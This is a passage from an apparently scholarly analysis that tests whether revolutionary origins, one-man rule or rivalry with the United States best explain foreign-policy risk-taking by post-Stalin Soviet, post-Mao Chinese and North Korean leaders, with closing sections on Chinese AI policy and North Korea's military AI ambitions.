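The Soviet Union allows a partial test of these explanations because it lasted 38 years after Stalin, the last of its revolutionary leaders, died in March 1953. If his character had been the main source of Soviet risk-taking, the country should have become more cautious after his death.

At first it did. Within two weeks, his successors decided to seek an end to the Korean War, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. The new leaders also dropped Stalin's territorial claims on Turkey, and in 1955 they agreed to withdraw Soviet troops from Austria. The country still had the same party, army and main enemy, so the speed of the change suggests that the leader had mattered. (The war in Korea had reached a stalemate, so some of this might have happened anyway.)

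The caution did not last. In 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass but revived the demand in 1961. In 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles and about 40,000 troops to Cuba. American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The crisis that followed was probably the closest the two countries ever came to nuclear war.

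Stalin had arguably been more careful than this. He lifted his blockade of West Berlin in 1949 instead of fighting over it. He approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 but kept Soviet ground troops out. A simple theory in which revolutionary leaders gamble and their successors don't would wrongly predict that Stalin was the less careful of the two.

Khrushchev did not necessarily inherit the founders' taste for risk. He is an awkward example of a successor because he was active in workers' organisations during the upheavals of 1917 and joined the Bolsheviks the next year. A coder using the broad measure could argue that he was a former rebel himself.

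Khrushchev also had different weapons and fears from Stalin. Stalin had no atomic bomb until 1949 and never had missiles he could have sent to Cuba. By 1962 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, as well as shorter-range ones in Turkey, and it had backed a failed invasion of Cuba the year before. Historians still debate how much Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, reduce the American lead or gain leverage over Berlin. All three motives involve avoiding a loss or a position of weakness, and a leader can take a large gamble for such reasons without liking risk in general.

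The crisis also put a revolutionary leader, Castro, and a successor, Khrushchev, on the same side, and Castro was willing to go further. At the height of the crisis, he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should not let them strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a Soviet first strike and rejected it. He withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove the missiles from Turkey. Castro was under greater pressure, however, because he expected an invasion within days.

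Weak checks on the leader do not fully explain the crisis either. Stalin would score near the top on Colgan and Weeks's eight questions, but Khrushchev would score lower because his colleagues had real power over him. In 1957 most of the Presidium, the party's ruling body, tried to remove him, and he survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. In May 1962 the Presidium could have stopped his Cuban plan but approved it, although one of its senior members, Anastas Mikoyan, had doubts.

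The same colleagues removed Khrushchev in October 1964. They complained mostly about his domestic policies, but a report his critics prepared for his removal also attacked his conduct over Cuba. Stalin had faced nothing similar after the much greater disaster of 1941, when he ignored warnings of the German invasion. By one account that Levitsky and Way repeat, he seemed to expect arrest when other Soviet leaders came to his country house days after the invasion, but they left him in power. The party had become better at punishing a leader for his mistakes, though it still did little to prevent them.

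Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev, is a clearer example of a successor, since he was only ten at the time of the revolution. He ruled with a group of senior colleagues and avoided another confrontation like the one over Cuba. In 1972 he signed the first agreements with the United States to limit strategic nuclear weapons. He also sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep it under Soviet control.

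Brezhnev was ill when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and a small group of ministers largely made the decision, so neither a bold leader nor one-man rule explains it. In March the Soviet leadership had refused the Afghan government's request for combat troops because it thought a war there would do more harm than good. By December several of the same men had changed their minds, partly because they feared that Afghanistan's new ruler would turn to the United States. Two years later the leadership faced a similar choice over Poland and decided not to invade. The regime and its senior figures had barely changed, so the decisions must have differed because of how they judged each situation.

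American leaders took risks comparable to those of Soviet leaders after Stalin. Kennedy approved the 1961 invasion of Cuba, and Lyndon Johnson sent half a million troops to Vietnam. Neither had a rebel past or led a revolutionary state. The Soviet record after Stalin would be evidence that revolutionary states stay prone to risk after their founders are gone only if it were clearly riskier than the American record, which is hard to show.

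The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was born in 1931 and had no part in the revolution or the Second World War. He withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. At home, he took an enormous risk that a count of militarized disputes would not include. He loosened the party's control, and within a few years the Soviet Union no longer existed.

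## What does China's record since Mao show?

China has used less force abroad since Mao Zedong died in 1976 than it did under him. Deng Xiaoping, a veteran of the revolution, ordered its only war since then, against Vietnam in 1979. Xi Jinping has pressed China's territorial claims harder than the two leaders before him but has not started a war. The passing of the founding generation is only one possible reason for the decline in the use of force, because over the same period China also settled most of its land borders, grew rich and became the main rival of the United States.

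### How much force has each leader used?

Johnston (1998), in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992*, took China's cases from a worldwide list of 2,042 militarized interstate disputes. Until about 1990, China was in more of them than any other major power except the United States. Johnston warned against concluding that China was the world's second most aggressive power, because the list includes every dispute a state was in, whoever started it. The United States, which ranked first, had no former rebel as president in those years.

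Once China was in a dispute, its average level of hostility was higher than the norm, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of disputes then fell. Johnston gives China's rate in the early 1990s as 0.3 a year, the lowest of any major power, compared with 2.6 for the United States and 2 for France. He also says that China had had only three disputes by that point in the decade, which would be closer to one a year. Both figures are well below the American and French rates, but he rightly warns that three disputes are too few to show a trend.

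Johnston counted disputes by year and decade, not by leader, but his scale for measuring violence allows a rough comparison of leaders. It multiplies the type of action, coded from 1 to 21, by the level of hostility, from 1 to 5. A show of ships scores 9 × 3 = 27, occupying territory 15 × 4 = 60, a clash between troops 17 × 4 = 68, and a war 21 × 5 = 105. The last column of the table gives the score, worked out by hand, for each leader's most violent episode.

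| Leader | Part in the revolution | Main uses of force | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, 1949–76 | Led it | Korea 1950–53, Taiwan Strait 1954–55 and 1958, India 1962, Soviet border 1969, Paracel Islands 1974 | 105 |
| Deng, 1978 to early 1990s | Senior political commissar | Vietnam 1979 and later border fighting, Spratly Islands 1988 | 105 |
| Jiang Zemin, 1989–2002 | Student in the Communist underground | Mischief Reef 1995, missile tests near Taiwan 1995–96 | 60 |
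| Hu Jintao, 2002–12 | None (born 1942) | Standoffs at sea with American and Japanese ships, Scarborough Shoal 2012 | 60 |
| Xi, since 2012 | None (born 1953) | Clash with India 2020, pressure on the Philippines, drills around Taiwan | 68 |

The scores drop after Deng and rise slightly under Xi. Wars of very different scale can receive the same score. The month-long war with India in 1962 scores 105, as does the Korean War, in which about 197,000 Chinese soldiers died by China's official count. No Chinese leader since Mao has accepted losses close to that.

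A list of clashes also leaves out the occasions when China could have fought but did not. Johnston criticized an earlier study by Gerald Segal on these grounds, because it looked only at nine cases where China had used force. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist Taylor Fravel instead examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. China offered compromises in 17 of them and used force in six. Many of the compromises date from the early 1960s, when Mao settled borders with Burma, Nepal, Pakistan and others. Fravel concluded that China was most likely to fight when its hold on a claim was weakening.

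China now has border treaties with all 14 of its land neighbours except India and Bhutan. Johnston treated unsettled borders as a possible cause of disputes, and Mao's successors have had fewer of them, so some of the fall in violence might have happened whoever was in charge.

### Who started the 1979 war?

Deng had as strong a revolutionary background as any Chinese leader except Mao. According to the biographical entry *Deng Xiaoping*, he was a political commissar in the Communist forces from 1929 and chief of the general staff when China invaded Vietnam in February 1979. Vietnam had just overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's allies in Cambodia. It had also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, so Deng was gambling that Moscow would not attack China from the north.

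Deng tried to limit the risk of the 1979 war with Vietnam. He told President Jimmy Carter about the plan in advance, announced that the war would be short, and pulled the troops out within a month. In the 1980s, he cut the army by a million soldiers and negotiated the return of Hong Kong, but border fighting with Vietnam continued, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese in the Spratly Islands. Deng's revolutionary past was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why he was bolder in 1979 than in 1985.

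The datasets may not attribute the 1979 war to Deng. Archigos, the list of leaders behind the studies of former rebels, aims to name the person who really held power. But Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza explain in *Introducing Archigos* that for communist states they generally chose the party chairman. In 1979 that was Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, who kept the title until 1981. The usual account puts Deng in charge by the end of 1978, although some historians think it understates Hua's role. Coders would therefore attribute the war to Hua if they followed the general rule, but probably to Deng if they judged who held power.

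The choice makes no difference on the broad measure, because Hua also had rebel experience. He joined the Communists in 1938 and worked with their guerrillas.

It matters more for the narrow measure, revolutionary leadership. Hua's part in the revolution was too small to qualify. Deng's was probably large enough, but his government must also have transformed at least three of the seven areas Colgan lists. It clearly changed property ownership, by breaking up the collective farms, and arguably changed the official ideology, but a third area is harder to find. Deng was also 74 when he took charge, whereas Colgan's revolutionary leaders tend to be younger than other leaders. If neither man qualifies, China's only war since Mao began under someone who was not a revolutionary leader.

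Jiang is a borderline case too. He never fought, but he joined the Communist Party in 1946 as a student in Shanghai, where it was an underground organisation trying to overthrow the government. He has a better claim to be a former rebel than Narendra Modi does. If he counts as one, China's first leader with no rebel past was Hu, who took over in 2002. The decline in Chinese violence had begun more than ten years earlier, under former rebels.

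### What did Xi learn from his early life?

Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, was a guerrilla leader who became a vice premier. Joseph Torigian tells his story in *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025). In 1962, when Xi was nine, Mao purged his father over a novel that supposedly promoted a disgraced official. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, radicals abused and detained his father and denounced Xi himself. One of Xi's half-sisters died, apparently by suicide.

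At 15 Xi moved to Liangjiahe, a poor village in Shaanxi, and did farm work there for seven years. The party turned down several of his applications before admitting him in 1974. After university, he became a secretary to Geng Biao, an old comrade of his father's who held a senior post in the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

Nothing in this history makes Xi a former rebel. The Cultural Revolution is the only likely source of confusion, because Mao told young people that it was right to rebel. But the Red Guards who did so acted in the name of the leader in power, so even a prominent Red Guard would not count as a former rebel. Xi was mainly a victim of the movement.

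Hardship could have made Xi more willing to take risks, or less. Torigian argues that the family's suffering tied it more closely to the party, which taught its members to treat hardship as a test that strengthened them. A leader with that background might accept heavy losses for a cause. But Xi also saw what happens when a state loses control of its politics, which could have made him fear disorder above everything else.

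Research on early hardship supports both possibilities. A 2017 article by Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau compared American chief executives who had grown up in counties hit by natural disasters. Those who had seen moderately deadly disasters later ran their companies more aggressively, but those who had seen the worst ran them more cautiously. Bernile and his colleagues suggest that people who come through a danger without great harm learn to fear it less. Xi survived and rose to the top, but his family suffered badly, so he could belong in either group. The study is also weak evidence about Xi because it linked natural disasters to corporate decisions such as borrowing, rather than political persecution to decisions about war.

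Hardship is even less useful for comparing Xi with other Chinese politicians. The government sent about 17 million young people to the countryside, including Li Keqiang, who was Xi's premier for ten years and had a reputation for caution. Because so many officials of that generation went through rural exile, it can't by itself explain why some of them were bolder than others.

### Does Xi rule alone?

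Xi's position may matter more than his childhood. The table applies Colgan and Weeks's eight questions on personalist rule to him.

| Question | Answer for Xi | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's favour? | Yes | He promotes loyalists and has made others retire early |
| Does the leader choose most of the Politburo? | Yes | His associates have filled most of its seats since 2022 |
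| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Yes | He chairs the military commission, which took sole command of the armed police in 2018 |
| Is the Politburo a rubber stamp? | Disputed | Members report to him in writing each year, but their debates are secret |
| Has the leader overturned the military hierarchy or created his own forces? | Disputed | He reorganised the army in 2015–16 and has since removed most of its top commanders |
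| Has the leader killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers? | Disputed | Courts have jailed several generals, but officially for corruption |
| Does the leader keep officers out of most decisions? | Disputed | Few hold high party office, but this was also true before Xi |
| Does the heir or successor come from the first leader's family, clan or minority group? | No | Xi is not related to Mao and has named no heir |

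Xi scores between three and seven out of eight, depending on how one answers the disputed questions. Hu would have scored much lower because he had to share power with Jiang's allies. Jiang himself kept control of the military commission for two years after giving up the party leadership.

The evidence on appointments is the strongest. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes how Xi, at 69, set aside a 20-year-old norm that Politburo members retire at 68. He also made exceptions for several associates, while leaders with other patrons had to leave early. In 2018, he had the constitution changed to remove the presidency's two-term limit.

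The military purges have moved several of the disputed answers closer to yes. Six officers joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022. By the end of January 2026, the party had expelled or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli, of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission, which sounds more like a charge of dissent than of bribery. The one officer left, Zhang Shengmin, had run the army's anti-corruption work.

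The purges could raise or lower the risk of war. Zhang Youxia had fought against Vietnam and was one of the few senior officers with combat experience. Without Zhang, fewer people around Xi can tell him that an attack on Taiwan would fail. But an army that has just lost most of its top commanders is less ready for a difficult invasion, and a leader who distrusts his generals may not want to depend on them.

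Scholars disagree about how much Xi changed. Susan Shirk, in *Overreach* (2022), argues that China had developed real habits of collective leadership and that Xi dismantled them. Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), doubts that the rules ever restrained leaders much. Deng's career supports Fewsmith's view, because Deng dominated Chinese politics without ever being head of state or party leader. Asia Society takes a position between the two, arguing that the system already gave its top leader a lot of power and that Xi made fuller use of it.

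Observers also disagree about what the purges show about Xi's strength. They show that he can remove anyone, but many of the officers he removed were his own appointees. Having to keep replacing people he chose may mean that he has complete control over officers' careers but much less over what the army does.

### Has Xi become more willing to take risks?

The case that Xi Jinping has taken risks starts with China's actions in the South China Sea. From 2013 to 2015 China built about 3,200 acres of artificial land on reefs that several countries claim, and it later put missiles and runways there. Chinese coast guard ships have since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them, although the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel.

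In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China acknowledged four deaths. These were the first deaths in fighting on that border in 45 years. China had moved large forces up to several points along the border that spring, which it is unlikely to have done without approval from its top leaders. But nobody outside China knows whether Xi ordered the fight itself or local officers let it happen.

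Pressure on Taiwan has grown the most. By the Taiwanese defence ministry's count, Chinese military aircraft entered the island's air defence zone about 380 times in 2020 and more than 3,000 times in 2024. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in August 2022, China fired missiles over the island and held drills around it. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

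But the same events show signs of caution. In the South China Sea, China mostly uses coast guard ships and water cannon rather than warships and guns. The soldiers at Galwan fought with clubs and stones because China and India had agreed not to use firearms near the border, and in October 2024 the two governments reached an agreement on patrols. In 2014, China moved an oil rig into waters claimed by Vietnam, but withdrew it a month early after violent protests in Vietnam. The drills around Taiwan have stopped short of a real blockade.

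These two descriptions can both be true. Xi accepts more frequent small risks than Jiang or Hu did, and avoids the single large risk that Deng took in 1979. The danger is that small risks add up. Suppose that each serious encounter has one chance in a thousand of getting out of hand. The chance that at least one of $n$ encounters does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is about 10 percent for 100 encounters and 39 percent for 500. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, but a leader who thinks of each step as safe can still end up running a large risk overall.

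Two crises over Taiwan show how hard it is to separate Xi's character from China's growing strength. In 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. Jiang's government responded with months of military exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports. In 2022, under Xi, China's response to a similar trigger was larger and closer to the island. But by then China had far more ships, aircraft and missiles, and Jiang might have done the same with them.

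In interviews in Beijing in 1996, Johnston found that many Chinese analysts privately considered the exercises during the earlier crisis a failure, because they had won Lee votes and worried China's neighbours. The only benefit these analysts saw was that future threats would be more credible. A government that reasons this way may stage more drills because it wants to avoid a war.

### What does China's AI policy show about risk?

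China's leaders want to lead in AI, or at least not depend on anyone else. In 2017 the government set a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which made independence more urgent. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in chips and basic software. The government has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them.

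Xi's wish for independence looks a lot like the one Fuhrmann and Horowitz found in former rebels such as Charles de Gaulle. Xi was never a rebel, so a rival that cuts off supplies can apparently produce the same attitude in a leader without that past.

The government also restricts its own AI companies. Since August 2023 firms have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. Rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on July 15, 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person step in when someone talked about suicide. In July, shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

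Such rules show that Beijing will slow down a product to keep control. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle catastrophic risk, because they mostly concern political content, addiction and harm to individual users. A model could pass a test of its political answers and still be able to help someone build a biological weapon.

Chinese officials talk about catastrophic risks. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Politburo session in 2025, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. That September, Chinese standards bodies published a safety framework that discusses the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Most of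 these statements are not binding, and some also serve China's aim of gaining more influence over international rules.

Most recently, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Axios and Reuters, Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two sides planned another exchange by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either side to slow its AI development.

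All of this is good evidence of ambition but poor evidence of how much risk Xi would accept. A government that spends heavily on chips may be very ambitious and still knowingly accept only a small chance of disaster to get what it wants. Better evidence would be a decision to continue a project after a serious warning, or to drop a safeguard because it took too long, but Chinese officials usually make such decisions in private.

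Decisions in other areas give mixed evidence. During the Covid pandemic, Xi's government was extremely cautious for almost three years, accepting enormous economic costs to keep deaths low. It then lifted most restrictions within weeks in December 2022, when many elderly people were still not fully vaccinated, and probably more than a million people died.

Beijing has also shown that it can restrain a powerful industry. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group two days before it was due, and a long campaign against other technology firms followed. If Xi became convinced that a kind of AI was too dangerous, he could probably halt Chinese companies' work on it faster than an American president could halt American companies' work.

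### Revolution, personal rule or rivalry?

The party's revolutionary origins explain some of what China is prepared to fight over. The civil war that brought the Communists to power left Taiwan outside their control, and no Chinese leader could easily give up the claim to it. But those origins have been the same since 1949, so they cannot explain why violence fell after the 1980s or why pressure on neighbours rose again later. They could even encourage patience. Lachapelle and colleagues include China among revolutionary regimes that survived more than half a century of strong external pressure, and a party that expects to last can wait for Taiwan.

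Personal rule fits the timing better, but not perfectly. China became more assertive at sea from about 2009 and took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, while Hu was still in office. Shirk partly blames Hu's weak collective leadership, in which the navy, the coast guard and other interests pushed their own projects and nobody restrained them. If she is right, both weak and strong leaders can produce risky policies. Xi has probably made policy more abrupt and harder to correct, which matters most in a crisis.

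Rivalry with the United States, together with China's growing power, explains the most. It explains why China has sought independence in chips, why it put pressure on Taiwan after contacts with Washington, and why the trend began before Xi. It explains the clash with India less well, although India's closer ties with the United States worried Beijing. In the 1990s, Johnston thought that a growing share of world power might satisfy China's wish for status and make disputes rarer. He added that this could fail if China's expectations also rose, which seems to be what happened.

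This judgement is tentative because Xi's rule has coincided with worsening relations with the United States. The next change of leader should provide a better test. If a successor with less personal control kept up the pressure on Taiwan and the drive for independence in AI, the rivalry would be the more likely cause. A quick change of course, like the Soviet one after Stalin's death, would suggest that Xi himself mattered more.

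## What does North Korea's record under three Kims show?

North Korea's record shows that leaders with no rebel past can take large risks with weapons. It can't show whether they do so because of the state's revolutionary origins or because one man holds all the power. The founder, Kim Il Sung, was a guerrilla, but his son Kim Jong Il and grandson Kim Jong Un inherited the job. Missile launches and nuclear tests have increased under each new leader, while deadly attacks on South Korea have become rarer.

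### How did a guerrilla's state pass to his family?

Kim Il Sung fought the Japanese as a guerrilla in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, during the 1930s. In *Centering the Periphery*, the historian Charles Armstrong (1995) checked the official story against Chinese and Japanese records. Kim belonged to the Chinese Communist Party, and from about 1934 to 1940 he fought in an army that it directed. The guerrillas beat off one Japanese attack in 1933 after 16 days, but in a single county they lost more than 500 fighters and killed 150 Japanese. By the early 1940s the Japanese had driven them out of Manchuria. In 1942, after retreating to the Soviet Union, Kim wrote frankly in a report that the guerrillas had fought unnecessary battles and killed innocent comrades in purges.

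Kim Il Sung was a rebel, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz code him as one, but his rebellion against Japan failed. Unlike Mao, he owed his position to the Soviet army, which occupied northern Korea in 1945. If he was overconfident when he invaded South Korea in 1950, his overconfidence did not come from beating Japan.

Levitsky and Way left North Korea off their list because of the Soviet role, which also makes the country a doubtful example of a revolutionary regime. Colgan's rules would probably exclude Kim Il Sung too, because he was the first leader of a new state.

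Official history turned the defeat into a victory. North Korean textbooks describe a Korean army under Kim's command and leave out the Chinese army. *North Korea's Partisan Family State* (Kwon and Chung, 2012) describes how Kim and his Manchurian comrades purged rival communist groups after the Korean War. By the end of the 1950s, nobody could challenge them. The national cemetery outside Pyongyang holds about a hundred of these guerrillas, but there was no state cemetery for soldiers who died in the Korean War until 2013.

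Kim Jong Il was a small child when Japan surrendered, so the regime had to invent his link to the struggle against Japan. His official biography says he was born in a secret guerrilla camp on Mount Paektu, a peak on the Chinese border that is sacred to many Koreans. According to Armstrong, both the camp and the birthplace are fictions. Kim Jong Il also ran much of the campaign to glorify his father in the 1970s and 1980s, which North Korean sources present as a son's devotion on behalf of the whole nation. When his father died in 1994, he had been preparing to rule for about 20 years.

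Famine soon followed. State media compared it with the "Arduous March", the guerrillas' retreat of about a hundred days in the winter of 1938–39, and told hungry people to show the same loyalty. Kwon and Chung point out that the comparison is flawed because a government, unlike a guerrilla band, cannot escape and leave civilians to look after themselves.

Hereditary rule was awkward for a communist party, since orthodox Marxists considered it feudal. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers and other official writing, describes how propagandists used the fall of the Soviet Union to justify hereditary rule. They claimed that communist theory had never solved the problem of replacing a leader without losing the revolution, and that keeping power in the family had. The handover to Kim Jong Il was already well under way by 1991, so this argument was convenient but was not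 the original reason for it.

Kim Jong Un had far less time to prepare. Kihl's *Nuclear Strategy, Political Succession and the Survival of the Kim Regime* dates his selection to after his father fell ill in August 2008, and his father died in December 2011. Kim Jong Un now appears at weapons tests with his daughter, Kim Ju-ae, who was photographed at a cruise missile launch in March 2026.

Each heir inherited a claim to rule that depends on a story about armed struggle. That claim would make it hard for even a timid leader to disarm or make peace with the old enemies, so this record doesn't show that a taste for risk runs in the family.

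### How do the three leaders compare?

The launch counts in the table come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023, updated January 2026). Kim Il Sung's yearly rate covers the years from 1984, when North Korea first tested a ballistic missile.

| Leader | Rebel past | Missile launches | Launches a year | Nuclear tests | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Il Sung, 1948–94 | Yes | 17 | 1.7 | 0 | Korean War, commando raids, bombing of an airliner in 1987 |
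| Kim Jong Il, 1994–2011 | No | 44 | 2.5 | 2 | Naval clashes, sinking of a warship and shelling of an island in 2010 |
| Kim Jong Un, since 2011 | No | More than 272 by the end of 2025 | 19 | 4 | Landmines that maimed two soldiers in 2015 |

Other sources give quite different totals. *North Korean Leaders' Personality Reflection on Provocation Patterns* (Lim and Ko, 2020) gives 15, 16 and 91 launches for the three leaders. Euronews' *Video. North Korea fires suspected ballistic missile into sea* (2022) gives 9, 22 and 62 rounds of ballistic missile tests, each of which can include several missiles. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) counts only missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists one launch between 1994 and 2002, while CSIS Beyond Parallel's *DPRK Provocations Possible Around South Korean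 Elections* also lists anti-ship missiles in 1995 and 1997.

Kim Jong Un has launched about five to twelve times as many missiles a year as his father did, depending on the source.

Violence against South Korea, by contrast, fell. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) counts infiltrations and local provocations, a category that covers armed agents, border shootings and naval clashes but not missile tests. There were 1,336 in the 1960s, or about 134 a year, and about 24 a year in the 2000s, entirely under Kim Jong Il. There were only 14 from the start of 2016 to November 2020, all under Kim Jong Un, according to that paper combined with the separate yearly figures in the *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018).

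The late 1960s were the most dangerous part of Kim Il Sung's rule after the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Actions, 1950* reports that North Korea sent 3,693 armed agents south between 1954 and 1992, a fifth of them in 1967 and 1968. In January 1968 a commando team tried to kill South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, in his official residence. Two days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*.

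South Korea's figures understate recent incidents. The ministry lists one for 2020, an exchange of fire at the border in May. But in June North Korea blew up the two governments' joint liaison office, and in September its soldiers shot dead a South Korean official adrift at sea. Even so, adding these two incidents would barely change the trend.

### What do the counts miss?

Much of the rise in launches reflects North Korea's growing technical ability. The country got its first Scud missiles, through Egypt, in 1976 and took eight years to copy and test them. Kim Il Sung could not have launched an intercontinental missile in 1968, even if he had been willing to take the risk. His grandson, Kim Jong Un, inherited engineers, factories and designs. The missiles have also become more reliable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about half of launches failed up to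 1994, 23 percent from then until 2011, and 15 percent between 2011 and 2023.

The purpose of the launches has changed too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found that under Kim Jong Un the army began firing missiles from all over the country instead of from a few test sites, which is how an army trains crews to use weapons it already has. South Korean officers thought a May 2025 launch might have been meant to check missiles for export. More launches can therefore mean more weapons in service, with no change in how much risk the leader accepts.

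Testing a weapon is also different from risking a war. The danger from any kind of provocation in a year is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. Kim Jong Un's 19 launches a year would be as dangerous as the 134 incidents a year of the 1960s only if the average launch were about seven times as likely to start a war as the average incident. That seems improbable. Nearly all the missiles fall into the sea, while the incidents of the 1960s included commando attacks and ambushes of American soldiers. (Many others were minor, so the comparison is a loose one.)

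The long handovers also make the comparison less clear. Kim Jong Il already had great power in the 1980s, and the agent who planted the bomb on the South Korean airliner in 1987 said the order came from him. Lim and Ko report that Kim Jong Un, already the chosen heir, was deeply involved in the two attacks of 2010, which killed 50 South Koreans. If these accounts are right, the table attributes some of Kim Jong Il's violence to Kim Il Sung, and some of Kim Jong Un's to Kim Jong Il.

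### Did the revolution matter, or one-man rule?

North Korea's record cannot separate the two causes because both have been present since the late 1950s. The Kims have always governed in the name of the guerrilla struggle, and since then no institution has been able to refuse them.

The years before that are little help. Kim Il Sung took his greatest gamble, the invasion of the South, while rival factions still held places in the party. This is at most weak evidence against one-man rule as the cause of his boldness, because the invasion was a single decision and he needed Stalin's approval for it.

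Colgan and Weeks's measure of personalist rule adds to the problem because it gives a point for family succession. North Korea gets that point even if the heir has less control over his generals than his father had. The score therefore can't clearly show whether the heirs took risks because of their personal power or the legacy they inherited.

Some historians would reject the choice between the two explanations. According to a review in FPRI's *Explaining North Korea* (2018), Adrian Buzo's *Guerilla Dynasty* traces the country's militarism, one-man rule and hereditary succession to the founders' early political experiences. If Buzo is right, the guerrilla past still affects policy partly through personal rule, and a statistical study that held personal rule constant would miss part of that effect.

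Syria is a rough comparison. Hafez al-Assad took power in a coup in 1970, and his son Bashar, an eye doctor with no rebel past, inherited the presidency in 2000. American intelligence concluded that the building Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 was a nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Bashar seems to have taken a gamble similar to the Kims', though his family had no guerrilla war to live up to. This favours personal rule as the explanation, but only slightly, because Syria also had a powerful enemy next door.

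### Is Kim Jong Un a gambler?

There is a reasonable case that Kim Jong Un is a risk-taker. In 2013 he declared the armistice that ended the Korean War void and cut the hotline to Seoul. In 2017 he tested intercontinental missiles and his most powerful nuclear device, with an estimated yield of at least 140 kilotons, while Donald Trump was threatening "fire and fury". Since late 2024 he has sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine.

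Lim and Ko also cite psychologists who have called him narcissistic, ruthless and sadistic. These diagnoses are weak evidence because the psychologists judged him from a distance, partly by the provocations that his personality is supposed to explain. Lim and Ko describe all three Kims as narcissists, although they behaved very differently.

The other view is that Kim Jong Un wants the weapons in order to survive. Lim and Ko themselves warn against calling him irrational, because he launched no missiles in 2018 while he was negotiating with South Korea and the United States. CSIS Beyond Parallel found a similar pattern over 25 years of diplomacy, with fewer North Korean provocations when the United States was negotiating with the North. The correlation does not prove that talks cause restraint, since North Korea may agree to talk when it has already decided to hold back. But it does suggest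 that the government can reduce its provocations when it has a reason to.

Kihl likewise considers the nuclear programme a means of keeping the family in power. *Saving Socialism* connects the programme to the Soviet collapse, which convinced Pyongyang that it could not depend on another country's nuclear protection. The collapse can't have been the original motive, because Fuhrmann and Horowitz date North Korea's pursuit of the bomb from 1980, but it gave the heirs a strong reason to continue. So did the fate of Qaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died eight years later in an uprising that NATO supported from the air.

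The survival view explains more of what Kim Jong Un has done. He has accepted sanctions and isolation but mostly avoided the raids and bombings that could have brought an American attack. Even his decision to send troops to Russia fits this view, since he gets oil, money and military technology in return, and the fighting is thousands of kilometres from his border.

A ruler who wants to survive can still be very dangerous. A 2022 North Korean law allows a nuclear strike if an attack on the leadership appears imminent. In a crisis, Kim might use nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm because he feared waiting too long.

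### What can North Korea do with AI?

North Korea is not an AI-capable state. Stanford HAI counted no notable AI models from there for 2025. Its published research is modest and mostly applies known methods. Hyuk Kim, writing for the website 38 North in January 2024, found papers on war games, nuclear reactor safety and face mask detection, and noted that some North Korean scientists had worked with colleagues in China.

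North Korea's plans for military AI are more ambitious. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and wanted drones and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. He repeated this at another drone test that September. CSIS Beyond Parallel's *Database*, a list of more than 460 North Korean provocations since 1958, includes a May 2026 test of a cruise missile that supposedly uses AI to find its target in the last stage of flight. This appears to be the first time North Korea publicly claimed to have AI in a missile.

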